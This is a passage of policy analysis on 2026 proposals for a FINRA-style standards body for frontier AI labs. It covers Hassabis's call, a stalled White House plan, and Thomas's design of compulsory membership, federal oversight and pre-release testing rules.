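Most other proposals in 2026 copied finance instead. On 14 July, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the leading labs would pay for the body Hassabis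 proposed, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the one the White House was considering. The White House plan later stalled, and the labs began planning their own standards body.

FINRA is a useful precedent because its members compete. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that FINRA governs more than 3,000 rival firms. It can do this because brokers must join to trade, and it can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. A firm that follows the rules therefore doesn't have to worry that its competitors will leave. If this also worked for AI, compulsory membership could make cooperation easier for labs, as regional monopolies did for nuclear operators.

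Thomas proposes that Congress require every frontier lab to join such a body, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. The labs would help write its rules, which a new federal agency would approve and could enforce itself if the body failed to. The law would also protect the labs from antitrust suits over actions they took under it. In the ten-company example, a legal penalty of more than 1 would make each company spend on safety, whether or not it trusted the other nine.

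A body with perhaps a dozen members would be easier to watch than one with thousands, but each member would have far more influence over it. Thomas would give every lab a seat on the board and add independent directors. He admits the industry might capture the body, and relies on the federal agency to prevent this. FINRA's record is mixed too, since it failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud.

His rules could include a minimum period of testing before release, which would slow every lab's products without disadvantaging any of them. But his examples concern models that labs are about to release, and the danger can begin earlier. The nuclear Institute's inspectors, by contrast, watch a plant while it is running.
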